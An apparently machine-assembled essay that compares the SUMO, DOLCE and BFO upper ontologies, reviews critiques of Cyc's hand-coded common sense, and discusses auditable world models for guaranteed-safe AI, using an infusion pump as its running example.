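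One axiom in the 2001 version is stronger than its authors intended. They defined a continuous object, such as water or clay, as one whose parts all have the properties of the whole, "down to an unspecified level of granularity". The axiom omits that limit, so it implies that every part of a body of water, however small, is water. Anyone who adds that an oxygen atom is part of the water can then prove that the atom is water.

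Niles and Pease also objected to adopting Cyc's top level because its licensing was restrictive and it had not undergone extensive peer review.

### DOLCE

A group in Trento, Italy, developed DOLCE for a European project on the Semantic Web, a plan to make web pages readable by programs. Masolo, Borgo and colleagues (2003), in *WonderWeb Deliverable D18*, wanted to capture the categories behind natural language and common sense, whether or not those categories match physics. They distinguished enduring things, such as a person, from things that happen, such as a conference, but didn't commit to the claim that both kinds "really exist".

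DOLCE has four basic categories: endurants (things that are wholly present whenever they exist), perdurants (things that unfold in time), qualities and abstracts. One test for an endurant is whether a statement about its parts needs a date. "This keyboard is part of my computer" needs one, because someone may replace the keyboard tomorrow, but "my youth is part of my life" doesn't. So DOLCE has two relations, P(x, y, t) for "x is part of y at time t" and P(x, y) for parthood that doesn't depend on time.

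In DOLCE, a quality belongs to only one thing. The colour of one rose is distinct from the colour of every other rose, and its value at a given moment is a position in a space of possible colours. Masolo and colleagues took this distinction between a quality and its value from sentences such as "The color of this rose turned to brown in one week." Red can't turn brown, so the sentence must be about something that persists while its value changes. In the infusion-pump model, the patient's weight would be a quality, 70 kilograms would be its value, and axiom 1 would require the value to stay the same.

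DOLCE also allows two things to occupy the same place at the same time. If someone squashes a clay vase, the clay survives and the vase doesn't. Masolo and colleagues concluded that the vase and the clay must be two things, and added a relation of *constitution* to connect them.

DOLCE is written in a first-order logic with added symbols for necessity and possibility. Borgo, Ferrario and colleagues (2023) write in *DOLCE* that this language is too rich for programs to compute with the full theory, so engineers use simplified versions. DOLCE's core has stayed fixed for twenty years, and logicians have proved it consistent.

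Masolo and colleagues preferred a library of several top-level ontologies to having DOLCE become the universal standard. The library would spell out the differences between them, so that people could choose one knowing what it committed them to. They thought that knowing why two systems can't work together might sometimes be more useful than forcing them into a combined system that behaves unpredictably.

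### The Basic Formal Ontology

The philosopher Barry Smith and others developed the Basic Formal Ontology, or BFO, to make data consistent across biology and medicine. It has only 38 classes, according to *Basic Formal Ontology* (Otte, Beverley and Ruttenberg, 2021). Its main division is between *continuants*, which persist through time as wholes, and *occurrents*, which unfold over time.

Continuants differ in what they depend on:

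- An independent continuant, such as a heart, doesn't depend on anything else in this sense.
- A specifically dependent continuant, such as the mass of that heart, belongs to one bearer and ceases to exist when the bearer does.
- A generically dependent continuant, such as the text of a novel, lasts as long as at least one copy does.

Specifically dependent continuants include roles and dispositions. A person can stop being a surgeon without changing physically, so being a surgeon is a role. A heart can't lose its capacity to pump without changing physically, so that capacity is a disposition, and it is also a *function* because it evolved.

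BFO's developers are realists about these categories. They hold that a term in an ontology should refer to a *universal*, a repeatable feature of the world such as *electron* or *organism*, and that science is the best guide to which universals exist. They intend BFO to describe reality rather than anyone's language or concepts, and to change as science does.

### A heart, a flood and a debt

Applying the published definitions to three familiar things gives roughly these results:

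| | SUMO (2001) | DOLCE | BFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | A physical object whose parts are not themselves hearts | A physical object, made of tissue that counts as a separate thing | A material entity that bears a function, pumping |
| Flood | A process | A perdurant, either a process or a completed event | A process in which water participates |
| Debt | Something abstract, probably a relation between borrower, lender and sum | A social object, which exists in time but not in space | Either a role of the borrower or the content of an agreement |

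The systems largely agree about the heart but could differ on its tissue. The journal *Applied Ontology* asked the builders of the main upper ontologies to model the same few cases, an exercise that *Semantic Data for Humanities and Social Sciences (SDHSS)* (2024) calls instructive. In one case, a wooden table gets a new leg and is later demolished, but the wood remains. DOLCE treats the table and the wood as two separate things. Otte and colleagues' BFO model includes only a portion of wood that bears a "table function" for a while and then loses it. A program that merges data from the two systems and adds up the weight of everything in the room could count the table twice.

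The flood is a happening in all three ontologies, but DOLCE also requires the modeler to classify it as a process or an event. A happening is a process if two instances of it together are still the same kind of thing, as two stretches of running are still running. Otherwise it is an event, like a conference, since two conferences don't make a conference. By this test, water spreading over a valley for a week is a process, and "the flood of 1953" is an event. BFO doesn't require this choice. SUMO's builders found processes one of the hardest parts of their work, and eventually based their list on a classification of more than 3,000 English verbs.

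The systems disagree about how to classify a debt. It fits poorly among SUMO's abstract entities, which have no position in space or time, because a debt begins on one date and ends on another. DOLCE has a category that suits it, which also includes laws, currencies and assets. In BFO, a role ceases to exist when its bearer does, so a debt treated as a role of the borrower disappears when the borrower dies, although in law it usually passes to the estate. If the debt is instead treated as the content of an agreement, it survives the borrower but lasts only as long as some copy or memory of the agreement does.

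A careless translation could make this worse. If a programmer equates DOLCE's endurants with SUMO's objects because both are contrasted with happenings, every debt in a DOLCE database becomes a physical object, and the program will infer that each debt is located somewhere.

### From one standard to several

SUMO was meant to become a single public standard. An email list for developing the standard opened in May 2000, and that December the IEEE, an engineers' association that issues technical standards, approved a Standard Upper Ontology working group. Niles and Pease offered SUMO as the group's starting document. They estimated that the final standard would have between 1,000 and 2,500 terms, with about ten definitional statements for each.

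Members of the working group argued heatedly about the three- and four-dimensional views. Niles and Pease conceded that a single consistent ontology might be impossible. They described the logician Chris Menzel's suggestion that, in that case, SUMO could stay at the top with conflicting theories arranged below it, so that each path down would be consistent even though different paths contradicted one another. The group never produced a standard. In 2006 the custodians of the main upper ontologies met to consider how to connect them, and were still choosing between merging them, mapping them onto one another and extracting a smaller set of categories compatible with them all.

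BFO did better by starting with one community. The Open Biological and Biomedical Ontologies (OBO) Foundry is a collaboration that aims to maintain one ontology for each part of biology and medicine, without overlaps. Its first eleven principles were mostly good engineering practice, such as open access and proper documentation, and a later set included the use of BFO. Ceusters and Smith write in *A Unified Framework for Biomedical Terminologies and Ontologies* that most existing biomedical terminologies didn't meet the Foundry's requirements.

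The international standards bodies ISO and IEC then addressed top-level ontologies without choosing among them. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Top-level ontologies (TLO) — Part 1* (2021) requires any top-level ontology to provide definitions in ordinary language, axioms in both Common Logic and OWL 2, and evidence that it covers a broad range of subjects. Common Logic can express everything in first-order logic. OWL 2 is less expressive, but a program can always determine whether a statement in it follows from others. The standard uses the phrase "class or type" to stay neutral about whether universals exist.

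Part 2 (2021) standardises BFO, Part 3 (2023) standardises DOLCE, and Part 4 (2023) standardises a third system called TUpper. Part 5, on the Unified Foundational Ontology, was still a draft in 2026, when the German standards body invited comments until the end of August (DIN, 2026). SUMO has no part of its own. Hodkiewicz and Neumann describe another upper ontology, the Industrial Data Ontology, which ISO was due to publish in a separate series in 2026.

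BFO has come closer to being the only choice within the US government. According to *Capabilities* (2024), the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies adopted it in January 2024 as a baseline standard for all their formal ontologies. Along with it, they adopted the Common Core Ontologies, a set of more specific vocabularies built on BFO. Otte and colleagues counted more than 350 projects using BFO in 2021. *Grounding Realizable Entities* (2024) puts the number at more than 600, and *Basic Formal Ontology*, a page from the ontology research centre NCOR, puts it at more than 700.

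This growth shows that people will accept a common top level. It is weaker evidence that BFO lets them combine two projects' data and get correct answers, since the figures are only counts of projects that use it.

### Do the categories have to be real?

In *Ontological realism* (2010), Smith and Ceusters gave a practical argument for restricting an ontology to universals. People can combine concepts without limit, for example by forming *nausea and vomiting*, *nausea or vomiting* and *non-nausea* from *nausea* and *vomiting*. Different groups will pick different combinations, and their vocabularies will diverge. Combining universals doesn't always produce another universal. "Organism belonging to the King of Spain" describes real animals, but scientists don't treat them as a kind. If all ontology authors keep to the kinds established in settled science, they should arrive at much the same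 list. Smith and Ceusters compared this to agreeing on a single system of units before anyone starts measuring.

Smith and Ceusters were answering Gary Merrill of North Carolina State University, who had accepted many of their criticisms of older medical terminologies and saw promise in some of their proposals. He objected that neither the criticisms nor the proposals followed from realism about universals or required it. Smith and Ceusters replied that their realism was a method, not a doctrine. They said that someone who doesn't believe in universals can treat all talk of them as shorthand for what scientists believe or how they use words, and "still gain full practical advantage". In his rejoinder, Merrill (2010) still described the method as something they sought to impose on scientific ontologies.

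Smith and Ceusters conceded much of Merrill's case in their reply, because if people who reject universals get the full benefit of the method, the benefit must come from everyone following the same rules. They also acknowledged that there is no simple recipe for deciding which terms name universals, and left the decision to scientists in each field.

Lord and Stevens (2010), in *Adding a Little Reality to Building Ontologies for Biology*, objected to realism on practical grounds. Their main example was colour. Screen designers describe it by red, green and blue values or by hue, saturation and value, and printers by cyan, magenta, yellow and black. An ontology of qualities built on realist principles had adopted hue, saturation and value and defined red as light of roughly 630 to 750 nanometres. But it didn't record that this was one model among several because, on the realist view, it described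 colour itself. Lord and Stevens thought an ontology should state which model it uses. They found the same problem with concentration, citing a list of 13 measures. The variable c in the pump model would need a label identifying which measure it uses.

Mathematics caused them similar trouble. An ontologist may want to record that a DNA molecule has four units, but it isn't clear that the number 4 is a universal with instances. *A Husserlian ontology of the science of physics* (2026) argues more broadly that BFO must either expand to include mathematics and the sciences based on it, or give up its claim to be the top level. This matters for a safety model because its axioms are largely equations.

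BFO's developers can answer part of this. *The Common Core Ontologies* (2024) points out that language and concepts are also part of reality, so a realist ontology can describe them. Otte and colleagues show how to do this for a walking speed. The walk is a process, the measurement is a piece of information about it, and the text "2 miles per hour" is attached to whatever carries the information. Converting the figure to kilometres per hour adds a second carrier but leaves the measurement unchanged. The same method could cover rival colour models. But it takes several linked entities to record one speed, and Lord and Stevens had complained that realism makes models too complex.

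BFO's requirement that every class have real instances is a more serious problem for safety. Dumontier and Hoehndorf (2010) criticised it in *Realism for scientific ontologies* because it is often hard to show that something of a given kind exists. A safety model has to describe accidents that have never happened and may never happen. BFO's developers could describe a hazard as a disposition of the pump, since a disposition can exist without ever taking effect. But their definition requires some dispositions of each type to take effect, so an unprecedented failure would have to be classed under a broader type. DOLCE doesn't have this problem, because its logic covers everything possible, whether or not it exists.

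### Lenat's contrary view

Lenat thought the choice of top level mattered much less than this suggests. His example was the Electronic Dictionary Research project (EDR), a large Japanese effort to build dictionaries for language software. He thought its top level was poor, but that a poor top level only makes a knowledge base longer.

Suppose an ontology first divides everything into living and non-living things and has no category for physical objects. Its authors then have to state twice that unsupported things fall, once for each group. If 1,000 rules out of a million cut across the division, the authors have to write 1,000 more assertions, an increase of 0.1 percent. The repetition is untidy, but the program can still draw all the necessary conclusions.

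In *The Theoretical Status of Ontologies in Natural Language Processing*, the linguist John Bateman (1992) found Cyc's own top level "not very deep, somewhat tangled", and able to support only limited inferences. Cyc's staff put things in different categories if different inferences applied to them, but they hadn't made clear which inferences counted. Bateman argued that no organisation of knowledge suits every purpose, so an ontology's designers must first decide what it is for. Otherwise they will find it hard to keep different areas consistent, and extra rules won't solve that.

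Lenat's argument works best for a single knowledge base, whose staff all use the same top level, good or bad. But if two authors work separately, and one holds that nothing is both an object and a process while the other holds that everything is a bit of both, extra assertions won't reconcile them. Still, Lenat's point suggests that authors who want their models to fit together should worry more about choosing the same top level than about finding the best one. Length is also a bigger problem in a safety model than it was in Cyc, because people have to read and check every axiom.

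### What a shared top level could give a safety model

Suppose two manufacturers each prove that their infusion pump stays below the limit of 7 milligrams an hour for a 70-kilogram patient. Each pump may deliver up to 6.98 milligrams an hour. If a nurse connects both pumps to the same patient with the same drug, the patient may receive almost 14 milligrams an hour. Both proofs are still valid, because each covers only one pump.

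If both manufacturers describe an infusion as a process and use the same relations to connect it to the patient and the drug, an engineer can write a specification that covers every pump at once:

c₁ × r₁ + c₂ × r₂ + … ≤ L × w

The sum covers every infusion of that drug into that patient. A verifier with both models will now find that the pumps can together exceed the limit. Without shared terms, someone would first have to work out that one company's "delivery" is the other's "infusion event".

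A shared definition of quantities would help too. In SUMO, a physical quantity consists of a number and a unit, so 1 metre and 39.37 inches are different quantities that an axiom makes equivalent. A form built this way would require a nurse who enters 44 for a child's weight to include a unit. The program could then convert pounds to kilograms, though the nurse could still choose the wrong unit.

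Even with the shared vocabulary, the verifier would not account for a second pump unless someone recorded it or the model allowed for unrecorded pumps. The general categories also leave open whether the drug stays evenly mixed in the bag and whether the motor can run more than 5 percent too fast. Two authors can place *flow rate* in the same category but mean different things by it, for instance the flow at the motor and the flow into the vein. Assigning things to categories is also unreliable, since experts in experiments have often disagreed about which category a thing belongs to.

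If one manufacturer uses BFO and the other uses DOLCE, as the ISO standard permits, someone must also write a translation between the two ontologies. The safety proof then depends on that translation, so the auditors of the two models must check it too.

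## The case that hand-coding knowledge of the world fails in principle

Lenat and the builders of upper ontologies disagreed about how much the top categories matter, but they all assumed that people can write down general knowledge of the world as formal statements. If that is false, Cyc would have failed whatever its management or budget. Critics have attacked the assumption in different ways. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that common sense is mostly skill, which people can't turn into statements. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, argued that very little human thinking is deduction from statements. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, argued that methods that exploit growing computing power eventually outperform those that rely on knowledge people build in.

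### Skills that people can't state

Dreyfus had been arguing against rule-based AI since 1965. Around 1990 he and Lenat took opposite sides in a television series about computers. Lenat put Cyc's chance of success at 60 percent, and Dreyfus, by his own account, "made some unconvincing objections". Dreyfus (1992) argued against Cyc at greater length in *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

Dreyfus began with how people learn. A beginner at chess applies rules to features that anyone can pick out, such as which side has more pieces. A more experienced player notices a weakness on the king's side, which depends on the whole position. A grandmaster usually just sees the right move. Feigenbaum had argued that people who learned to tie their shoelaces by following a rule must still be following it unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that this is like saying cyclists who learned with training wheels now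 ride with invisible ones. Adults are experts at everyday life, so if experts no longer use rules, Cyc's staff may have been trying to write down rules that aren't in anyone's head.

His main example was gift-giving. In a society that the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu studied, someone who receives a gift must wait before giving one back, and must give something different. Returning an identical object at once is an insult. A programmer could enter that as a rule, but the right delay and the right difference vary with the occasion, and members of the society judge them without working anything out. Someone who has mastered the custom can even give a new kind of gift that everyone recognises as exactly right. A knowledge base that lists what counts as a gift would leave out this skill.

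Dreyfus also doubted that a program could find the relevant facts in a large knowledge base. Each added fact gives the program more to search, whereas people who know more about a situation usually find it easier to recall what matters. Lenat acknowledged that searches slow down as knowledge grows, and planned to add knowledge about where to look. Dreyfus thought this would only give the program more to search.

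Lenat's best reply was that Cyc had to understand people with skills but didn't need the skills itself. His team would describe perception, emotion and movement in enough detail for the program to reason about them. This is often enough. For example, a doctor who can't play the piano can still predict how a broken wrist will affect a pianist's concert season. Cyc's record on relevance is mixed, since its specialised modules were fast but its general theorem prover was too slow to be useful.

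Dreyfus himself wrote that nobody had proved this kind of AI impossible. He thought he had shown there was no good reason to expect it to work, which is a weaker claim than saying it fails in principle.

Language models have made Dreyfus's position harder to assess. He had suggested that people may need bodily skills to acquire common sense, even from books. Lenat's side had cited Madeleine, a woman blind from birth and unable to read braille, who learned about the world from books others read to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings, social skills and a body that moved through the world. A language model has no body, yet it can give sensible advice about gifts. However, it stores what it has learned as billions of numbers rather than as facts and rules, much as Dreyfus would have expected.

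A safety model can avoid part of this problem. A nurse may sense that a patient looks wrong without being able to say why, and the neural network that controls the infusion pump may acquire a similar skill. The axioms don't have to describe that skill, because they only limit what the pump can do to the patient. The problem returns if the specification itself depends on skilled judgement, as with a rule that a care robot must never humiliate a patient.

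### How little of thinking is deduction

McDermott had once held the view he attacked. Reichgelt's (1987) review of the dispute listed him among the "logicists", along with Patrick Hayes and AI co-founder John McCarthy. Hayes had proposed in the late 1970s that researchers first write down everyday physics in logic and work out later how programs would use it.

In *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), McDermott argued that writing down knowledge before writing the program that uses it makes sense only if much of thinking is deduction. When a program only deduces, the statements alone determine what follows, so people can judge them before the program exists. With other kinds of inference, the conclusions also depend on the program.

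He argued that most inferences are not deductive. Someone who sees an empty soda cup may conclude that somebody drank the soda, but somebody might have spilled it. Likewise, nobody can prove that leaving at noon will get them to the airport on time, because the taxi may break down.

Default reasoning was supposed to help with such cases, but in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), McDermott and his student Steve Hanks had presented a simple story that the existing versions of it could not handle. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at Fred. Under the axioms, firing a loaded gun at a person kills that person, and things stay as they are by default. People conclude that Fred dies. But the axioms also fit a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. In the expected story Fred stops being alive, and in the strange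 one the gun stops being loaded. Each story breaks the default once, so the logic gives no reason to prefer the first.

McCarthy replied in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) that his group alone had already produced two formalisms that solved Fred's problem. In a companion draft, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI*, he argued that the important question is which inferences a program can usefully make by deduction, whether or not people make them that way.

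Others accepted more of the critique. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, compared McDermott to a child who has stopped believing in Santa Claus and begs to be proved wrong. They thought he had understated the problems with logic. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed that deduction plays only a small part in reasoning. Two people with the same beliefs may be brilliant or hopeless depending on what they want, so a list of beliefs can't determine what they will think next. Doyle still wanted researchers to write down what they intend before they program it, and to include preferences and plans along with facts.

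Cyc differs somewhat from what McDermott attacked, since it weighs arguments for and against an answer. Still, its history partly supports him. Lenat's staff tried to record knowledge without tying it to particular uses, but ended up writing many of Cyc's reasoning modules for particular customers' problems.

McCarthy's notes contain the reply that matters most for safety proofs. He wrote that within a model of a situation, one does do "something very like proving a plan will work". Matching the model to the world, and deciding that the match is good enough, also takes other kinds of reasoning. For the infusion pump, deduction alone proves that the dose stays under the limit, but the engineers use tests and judgement to choose a margin for motor error. McDermott's argument doesn't undermine the proof, but it means that logic gives the engineers little help in choosing the axioms.

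### The bitter lesson

Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) describes a pattern in the history of AI. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and others overtook them with large-scale search or learning. Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computing. Over the few years of a typical project, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a system. Over a longer period, the growth in computing power matters far more. He concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

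A translation project at the software company ABBYY also fits the pattern. In the 1990s the company began to build a language-independent store of meanings by hand. *ABBYY's Bitter Lesson* (Daniil Skorinkin, 2024) reports that ABBYY spent more than $80 million on it before recognising that it couldn't compete with Google's statistical translation.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that people had designed the structure of image-recognition networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. This design builds in human knowledge, though a tiny amount compared with millions of hand-written rules, and Sutton had already allowed for it.

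Wolfram|Alpha, a question-answering service that Stephen Wolfram's company built from curated tables and algorithms, is a better counterexample. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, his obituary of Lenat, Wolfram blamed Cyc's reliance on logic. Cyc might contain the statement that Mars is a planet in the Solar System, whereas Wolfram|Alpha has an algorithm for computing its orbit. Lenat told him in 2009 that Cyc's team had been trying for years to do something like Wolfram|Alpha. So people can build a broad and useful store of knowledge by hand, at least where science has already supplied the tables and equations. But Wolfram|Alpha couldn't work out how many marbles Mary has left if she starts with seven and three fall down a drain, because that took common sense, which Wolfram had hoped to get from Cyc.

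### Lenat's "free lunch"

Lenat had an answer to Sutton long before Sutton made his argument. He believed that new knowledge has to attach to old knowledge, so he accused researchers who hoped to train a network from nothing of wanting a "free lunch". He and Marcus made the same criticism of language models in 2023.

Learned models now lead on common-sense tasks, so Lenat was wrong about what they could do. He was right that a program needs an enormous amount of knowledge, but he wrongly thought that someone had to put it into logic first. Learned models acquire it using a lot of computing power and the writing of millions of people. People leave most common sense unstated, as Lenat had noticed with Napoleon and Wellington, but it still shapes what they write. In almost every story, for example, the mourner outlives the person mourned. A program that learns to predict text does better if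 it picks up such regularities, even if no sentence states them.

Lenat's final proposal was to have language models translate English into CycL. This is also hard to reconcile with the charge, because his earlier argument implies that the models would need common sense to do it.

Wolfram suspects that language models could now generate a great many of Cyc's statements. He thinks their success "strongly suggests" that common sense doesn't require deep structured logic, though he adds that the models may be less efficient, and perhaps less reliable, than a symbolic system.

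These arguments all concern capability. Sutton ranked methods by how well the resulting programs perform, and by that measure Cyc lost. But people also need to be able to check a model used for safety, and they may not be able to check a learned model even if it is more accurate. McCarthy partly anticipated this problem in 1986. He wrote that the only way to beat the logicists was to find something much better that wasn't logic in disguise. He also bet that anyone who tried to express common sense in a form that people could communicate would end up reintroducing most of logic. Language models are the kind of alternative he asked for, but they don't show whether he was right about the second point, because they don't hold their knowledge in a form that people could communicate.

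Sutton's best examples even contain a hand-written world model. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, which later taught itself to play chess and Go, both got the rules of the game from their programmers. Search and learning replaced human advice about how to play. Guaranteed-safe AI proposes roughly this arrangement, in which machines find the moves using rules that people wrote. MuZero later learned without being given the rules, but a safety proof could still use the written ones.

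The analogy is weaker than it looks because people invented chess and know its rules exactly, while nobody has a complete list of the rules of a hospital ward. If the ward is as complex as Sutton thinks minds are, a model short enough to read will either leave out dangers or need safety margins so wide that the verifier rejects most useful plans. Developers may then prefer an unverified system that works better, which is how Sutton's argument applies to safety models.

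### What one project can prove

Opinions of Cyc vary. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called it "the most notorious failure in the history of AI" in *The Master Algorithm* (2015). The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Evaluating CYC: Preliminary Notes* (2016), thought the wording harsh but found the opinion common even among people who work on knowledge representation. Marcus, writing just after Lenat's death, judged Cyc "neither a success nor a failure". He quoted Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, who regards Cyc as the first demonstration that symbolic methods can capture significant portions of common sense. Forbus's group has used Cyc's representations for decades.

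These people disagree partly because they have so little evidence. Davis and Marcus reported in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contains and can do. Several organisations had evaluated it but kept the results private. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of Cyc was common sense and how much was specialised material for customers. In 2016 Davis suggested that Cyc's team pick any task they liked and show Cyc excelling at it. Wolfram asked for access for years and never got it, and Lenat eventually told him he was worried Wolfram would think it was "bogus".

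There was no control group either, because nobody gave a second team the same money to try a different method. The nearest thing to a comparison is a paper from DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, Gunning (2018) concluded that Cyc had not become a generally useful common-sense service, mainly because symbols are black or white and never quite match the human concepts they stand for. But he reached a similar conclusion about NELL, a Carnegie Mellon University program that had been extracting beliefs from the web since January 2010. NELL started with a small hand-made ontology and 10 to 15 examples of each category and relation. It had collected 120 million beliefs, but they were too shallow and inconsistent to support much reasoning.

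By 2018, both hand-coding and this kind of machine reading had fallen short. Someone who judged machine learning by NELL's results would have been wrong within a few years, which is a good reason to be cautious about judging all hand-written models by Cyc.

Some of Cyc's troubles would probably affect any team that writes common sense by hand, while others came from choices that Lenat or his company made:

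| Trouble | Likely source | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms omit premises that people supply without noticing | Writing by hand | Authors fill the gaps as easily as readers do |
| Sharp symbols don't fit loose everyday concepts | Writing by hand in logic | Gunning found this in all knowledge-based systems |
| General reasoning is too slow | The choice of a very expressive language | A simpler language allows faster reasoning |
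| Few outsiders used or corrected the knowledge base | The company | Most of it was proprietary |
| Nobody can say how well Cyc works | The company | It published no systematic evaluation |

Marcus called the proprietary licence the biggest problem with Cyc from an academic point of view. The licence explains why other researchers ignored the system, and outside criticism might have exposed mistakes earlier. It explains less well why the plan failed inside the company, where Lenat's staff had full access to the knowledge base and were still checking every axiom by hand after four decades.

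## The guaranteed-safe AI case for models that people can read and audit

Researchers in guaranteed-safe AI need a world model that people can check, not a program with common sense. They think people can produce such a model, though often with machines writing much of it.

### Why people should be able to read the model

AI developers mostly rely on testing, which can reveal dangerous behaviour but can't show that none remains. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users still got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI development to bridge building. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later helped engineers cut the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

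A theory helps only if it is right, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model that people can inspect. A pharmacist who reads axiom 2 of the infusion-pump model can object that the drug settles in the bag, which would be impossible if the assumption were hidden in a network's training data. Regulators and the public could challenge the assumptions too, as regulators already do in other safety-critical industries. Governments that distrust each other could check the same proof against the same model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this kind of checking helped make several nuclear treaties possible.

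People wouldn't have to read the proof, because a few hundred lines of code can check even a very long one. They wouldn't have to understand the AI system either. Researchers could instead try to make the system's own policy readable and prove things about it directly, but Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that the world model will often be simpler, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. They call it an empirical question which approach is easier in a given domain.

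### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to the world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. Some of the levels use *probabilistic causal models*, which state what causes what and how likely each effect is. Applied to the pump, the levels look roughly like this:

| Level | World model | For the infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the code. | A network trained on past infusions |
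| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A second network that predicts how the patient will respond |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test by seeing whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed | A program that proposes many accounts of how the drug acts, tested against those of pharmacologists |
| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps drafted by machine, that human experts audit in full | Axioms 1 to 4, after pharmacists and engineers have checked every line |
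| 4 | Models that someone has proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Axiom 4, derived from the physics of the motor and the fluid |
| 5 | None. The specification holds in every possible world. | A proof that the code never issues a command above its cap |

Level 5 ranks highest because a mistaken world model can't invalidate a guarantee that holds in every possible world. But a guarantee made without a world model can't cover most of the outcomes people care about.

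Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand on "Level 4 or 5", which seems to conflict with their own definitions. Level 5 has no world model, and Level 4 requires a proof from physics, which writing a model by hand doesn't provide. The pump model fits Level 3 better, and only once experts have audited all of it. Dalrymple and colleagues say the advantage of writing a model by hand is that it probably gives people the best understanding of its assumptions and of where it applies.

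A single system can mix levels. Engineers might model its sensors very rigorously and use something weaker for the people around it.

### Models that people can't write alone

Scientists already write models of epidemics and particle collisions by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that some systems, such as human users, the world economy or an ecosystem, may be too complex to model this way, and they describe several ways for machines to do more of the modeling.

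Language models could write the world model as a *probabilistic program*, which is code that includes random choices. People could probably read this code, especially if the language models had learned from code that people wrote. The world model could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audited it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the main difficulty to be making its predictions accurate.

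A program could also learn causal models from data. Many learning methods are confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations, so this program would estimate P(T | D), the probability of each theory T given the data D, rather than settle on a single theory. Calculating this exactly usually takes far too long, but neural networks can approximate it. To keep the theories readable, the program could favour those that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error. This would produce a Level 2 model, or Level 4 if it passed further checks.

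The most ambitious approach starts from physics. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, described it in 2023. Researchers would prove that each simple model is a *sound abstraction* of a more detailed one, meaning that it allows for everything the detailed one can do. A model of a fluid could rest on a model of molecules, and that on a model of atoms. This would reach Level 4 but require an immense amount of computation. Physics also isn't enough on its own, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells are like, which nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

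People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and they point out that such a model would be a human-level AI. They suggest listing the things a person might do, without probabilities, and having the verifier prove safety for each one. A pump model of this kind might list two possible actions for the nurse, entering the weight in kilograms or entering it in pounds, and the verifier would then reject the current cap on commands.

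### How the task differs from Cyc's

Neither Dalrymple and colleagues' discussion of world models nor Nora Ammann's 2025 reply to critics of guaranteed-safe AI mentions Cyc. Dalrymple and colleagues trace their separation of world model, specification and verifier to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961. The proponents describe the features that make a world model look easier to write, but the contrast with Cyc is an inference.

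The most important of these features is probably that the model needs to include only what is relevant to the specification, though this is less certain to save work than it looks. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, and somebody has to work out which effects those are. For example, a second pump feeding the same patient is relevant even if nobody thought of it. Noticing such things takes the kind of common sense that Lenat's staff spent decades trying to write down.

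The people who write a world model can also record their uncertainty more precisely than with Cyc's defaults. They can use probabilities where they have evidence for them and over-approximate the possible outcomes where they don't.

Some critics think the world is too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that if the model includes its own uncertainty, a less reliable model will give a weaker guarantee. They also argue that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that any system able to do so would show that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. But this second argument shows only that a machine could have such a model, perhaps in a form that nobody can read.

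They add that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer written assumptions to hidden ones, but it doesn't show that people can write them all down, which Cyc's staff struggled to do.

### The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis

In his 2022 draft, davidad stated a bolder version of the claim, which he called the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. It holds that people can train a world model accurate enough to help end the "acute risk period", when advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It also holds that a group of people would fully understand this model, in the sense in which people understand existing science. If this or any of the plan's other hypotheses were false, he expected people to find out before deploying anything, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

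A commenter on the draft pointed out that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long. The reply cited Google's codebase, which has several billion lines, each reviewed by at least three people. This shows that an organisation can review a huge amount of formal text. But programmers can also run their code to see whether it works, and nobody can test a world model against an accident that has never happened.

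In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie (2023) explained the plan to a wider audience, and davidad proofread their text. They imagined the model as a combination of Google Earth and two video games. Language models close to human level would draft it using about two million scientific papers, and people would verify it line by line. Davidad agreed that this would be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects, but thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

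Kolly and Segerie listed several difficulties, one being that nobody knew how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would have to cover. Its language would also have to accommodate differential equations, Markov chains and probabilistic logic programs, among other things. Fitting these kinds of mathematics into one language was much like the problem upper ontologies face in fitting all kinds of things into one scheme.

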